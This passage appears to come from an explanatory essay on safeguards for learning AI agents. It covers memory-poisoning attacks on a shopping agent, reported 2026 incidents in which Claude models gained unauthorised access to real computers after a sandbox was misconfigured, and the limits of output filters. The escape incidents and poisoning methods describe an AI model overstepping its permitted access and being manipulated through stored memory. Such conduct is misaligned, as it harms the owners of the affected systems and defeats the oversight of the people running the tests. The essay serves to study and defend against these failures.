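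The remaining defence is human approval for irreversible actions, such as deleting files or transferring money. It prevents the agent from learning by trial where a mistake would be permanent, and it slows every action that needs approval. None of the memory studies measures how often a reviewer would catch a poisoned action. Dong and colleagues' shopping agent stored a record only after a satisfactory result, which the user could judge, but the user was the attacker. The attacker's success rate was still 77% with one language model and 99% with another. A legitimate reviewer may do better, but only with a way to check the facts, because a draft email will look normal if the agent has stored a plausible false address for a colleague.

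### Escapes without an attacker

In 2026, agents reached real systems without outside interference. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computers during security tests. The company had switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the tests. The tests ran in a sandbox meant to make free exploration safe, but an error in a contractor's environment left it connected to the internet. In a letter to Anthropic, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, says that the first incident occurred in April and went undetected for about three months. According to the letter, one model recognised that publishing a software package would be an attack if its surroundings were real, but then concluded that it was still in a simulation. The UK AI Security Institute reported another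 incident, in which a model that had internet access by design took unauthorised actions online.

Anthropic responded by restricting training as well as testing, and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* (2026) lists real-time monitoring, stronger sandboxes and stricter training controls among the changes. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* also reports new rules for outside testers and the transfer of 150 product engineers to security work. According to ITPro, OpenAI had reported its own incident shortly before. It set out plans to improve security around such models and published an independent review by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

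A pause stops all exploration while it lasts, but it doesn't show that exploration will be safe afterwards. In a later assessment, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. It has since added tests for this problem, including a deliberately misconfigured security exercise that can't be solved within the rules. It is also removing training environments that reward misaligned behaviour, but says the most worrying behaviours are still difficult to find before release.

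### Guarantees that do not carry over

Computing the quadrotor's robust invariant set required a short list of state variables, a model of how thrust changed them, a limit on the wind and a formula for the distance to the floor. An office agent's state includes other people's inboxes, websites and the contents of its memory. Nobody has a reliable model of how an email will change these, or a general formula for how close an agent is to leaking a secret. Without them, a designer cannot compute a robust invariant set for the agent.

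The adversary's budget is also hard to define. A sensor error of 1 cm generally does less harm than an error of 1 m, but changing one character of an address can divert a message just as completely as rewriting the whole email. Bounding the number of altered characters therefore doesn't usefully bound the harm, and text has no obvious equivalent of the smoothness constants that safe tuning relies on. An operator could instead limit the number of false ratings or poisoned records, as the theory of corrupted rewards does, but anyone who can open accounts or send email can add more. The regret bounds also assume learners far simpler than a language model, such as a bandit with a fixed set of options.

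Unlike a quadrotor, which falls if its motors stop in flight, a software agent can usually stop safely. A separate program can block every message to an unapproved address, regardless of the model's inputs or memory. This enforces a state-wise constraint without a model of the adversary, provided that the program works and the agent has no other way to send messages. But the constraint covers only the recipient. Like Berkenkamp and colleagues' quadrotor, which met its performance limit until it crashed, an agent with a poisoned memory could satisfy the constraint while sending false information to an approved address.
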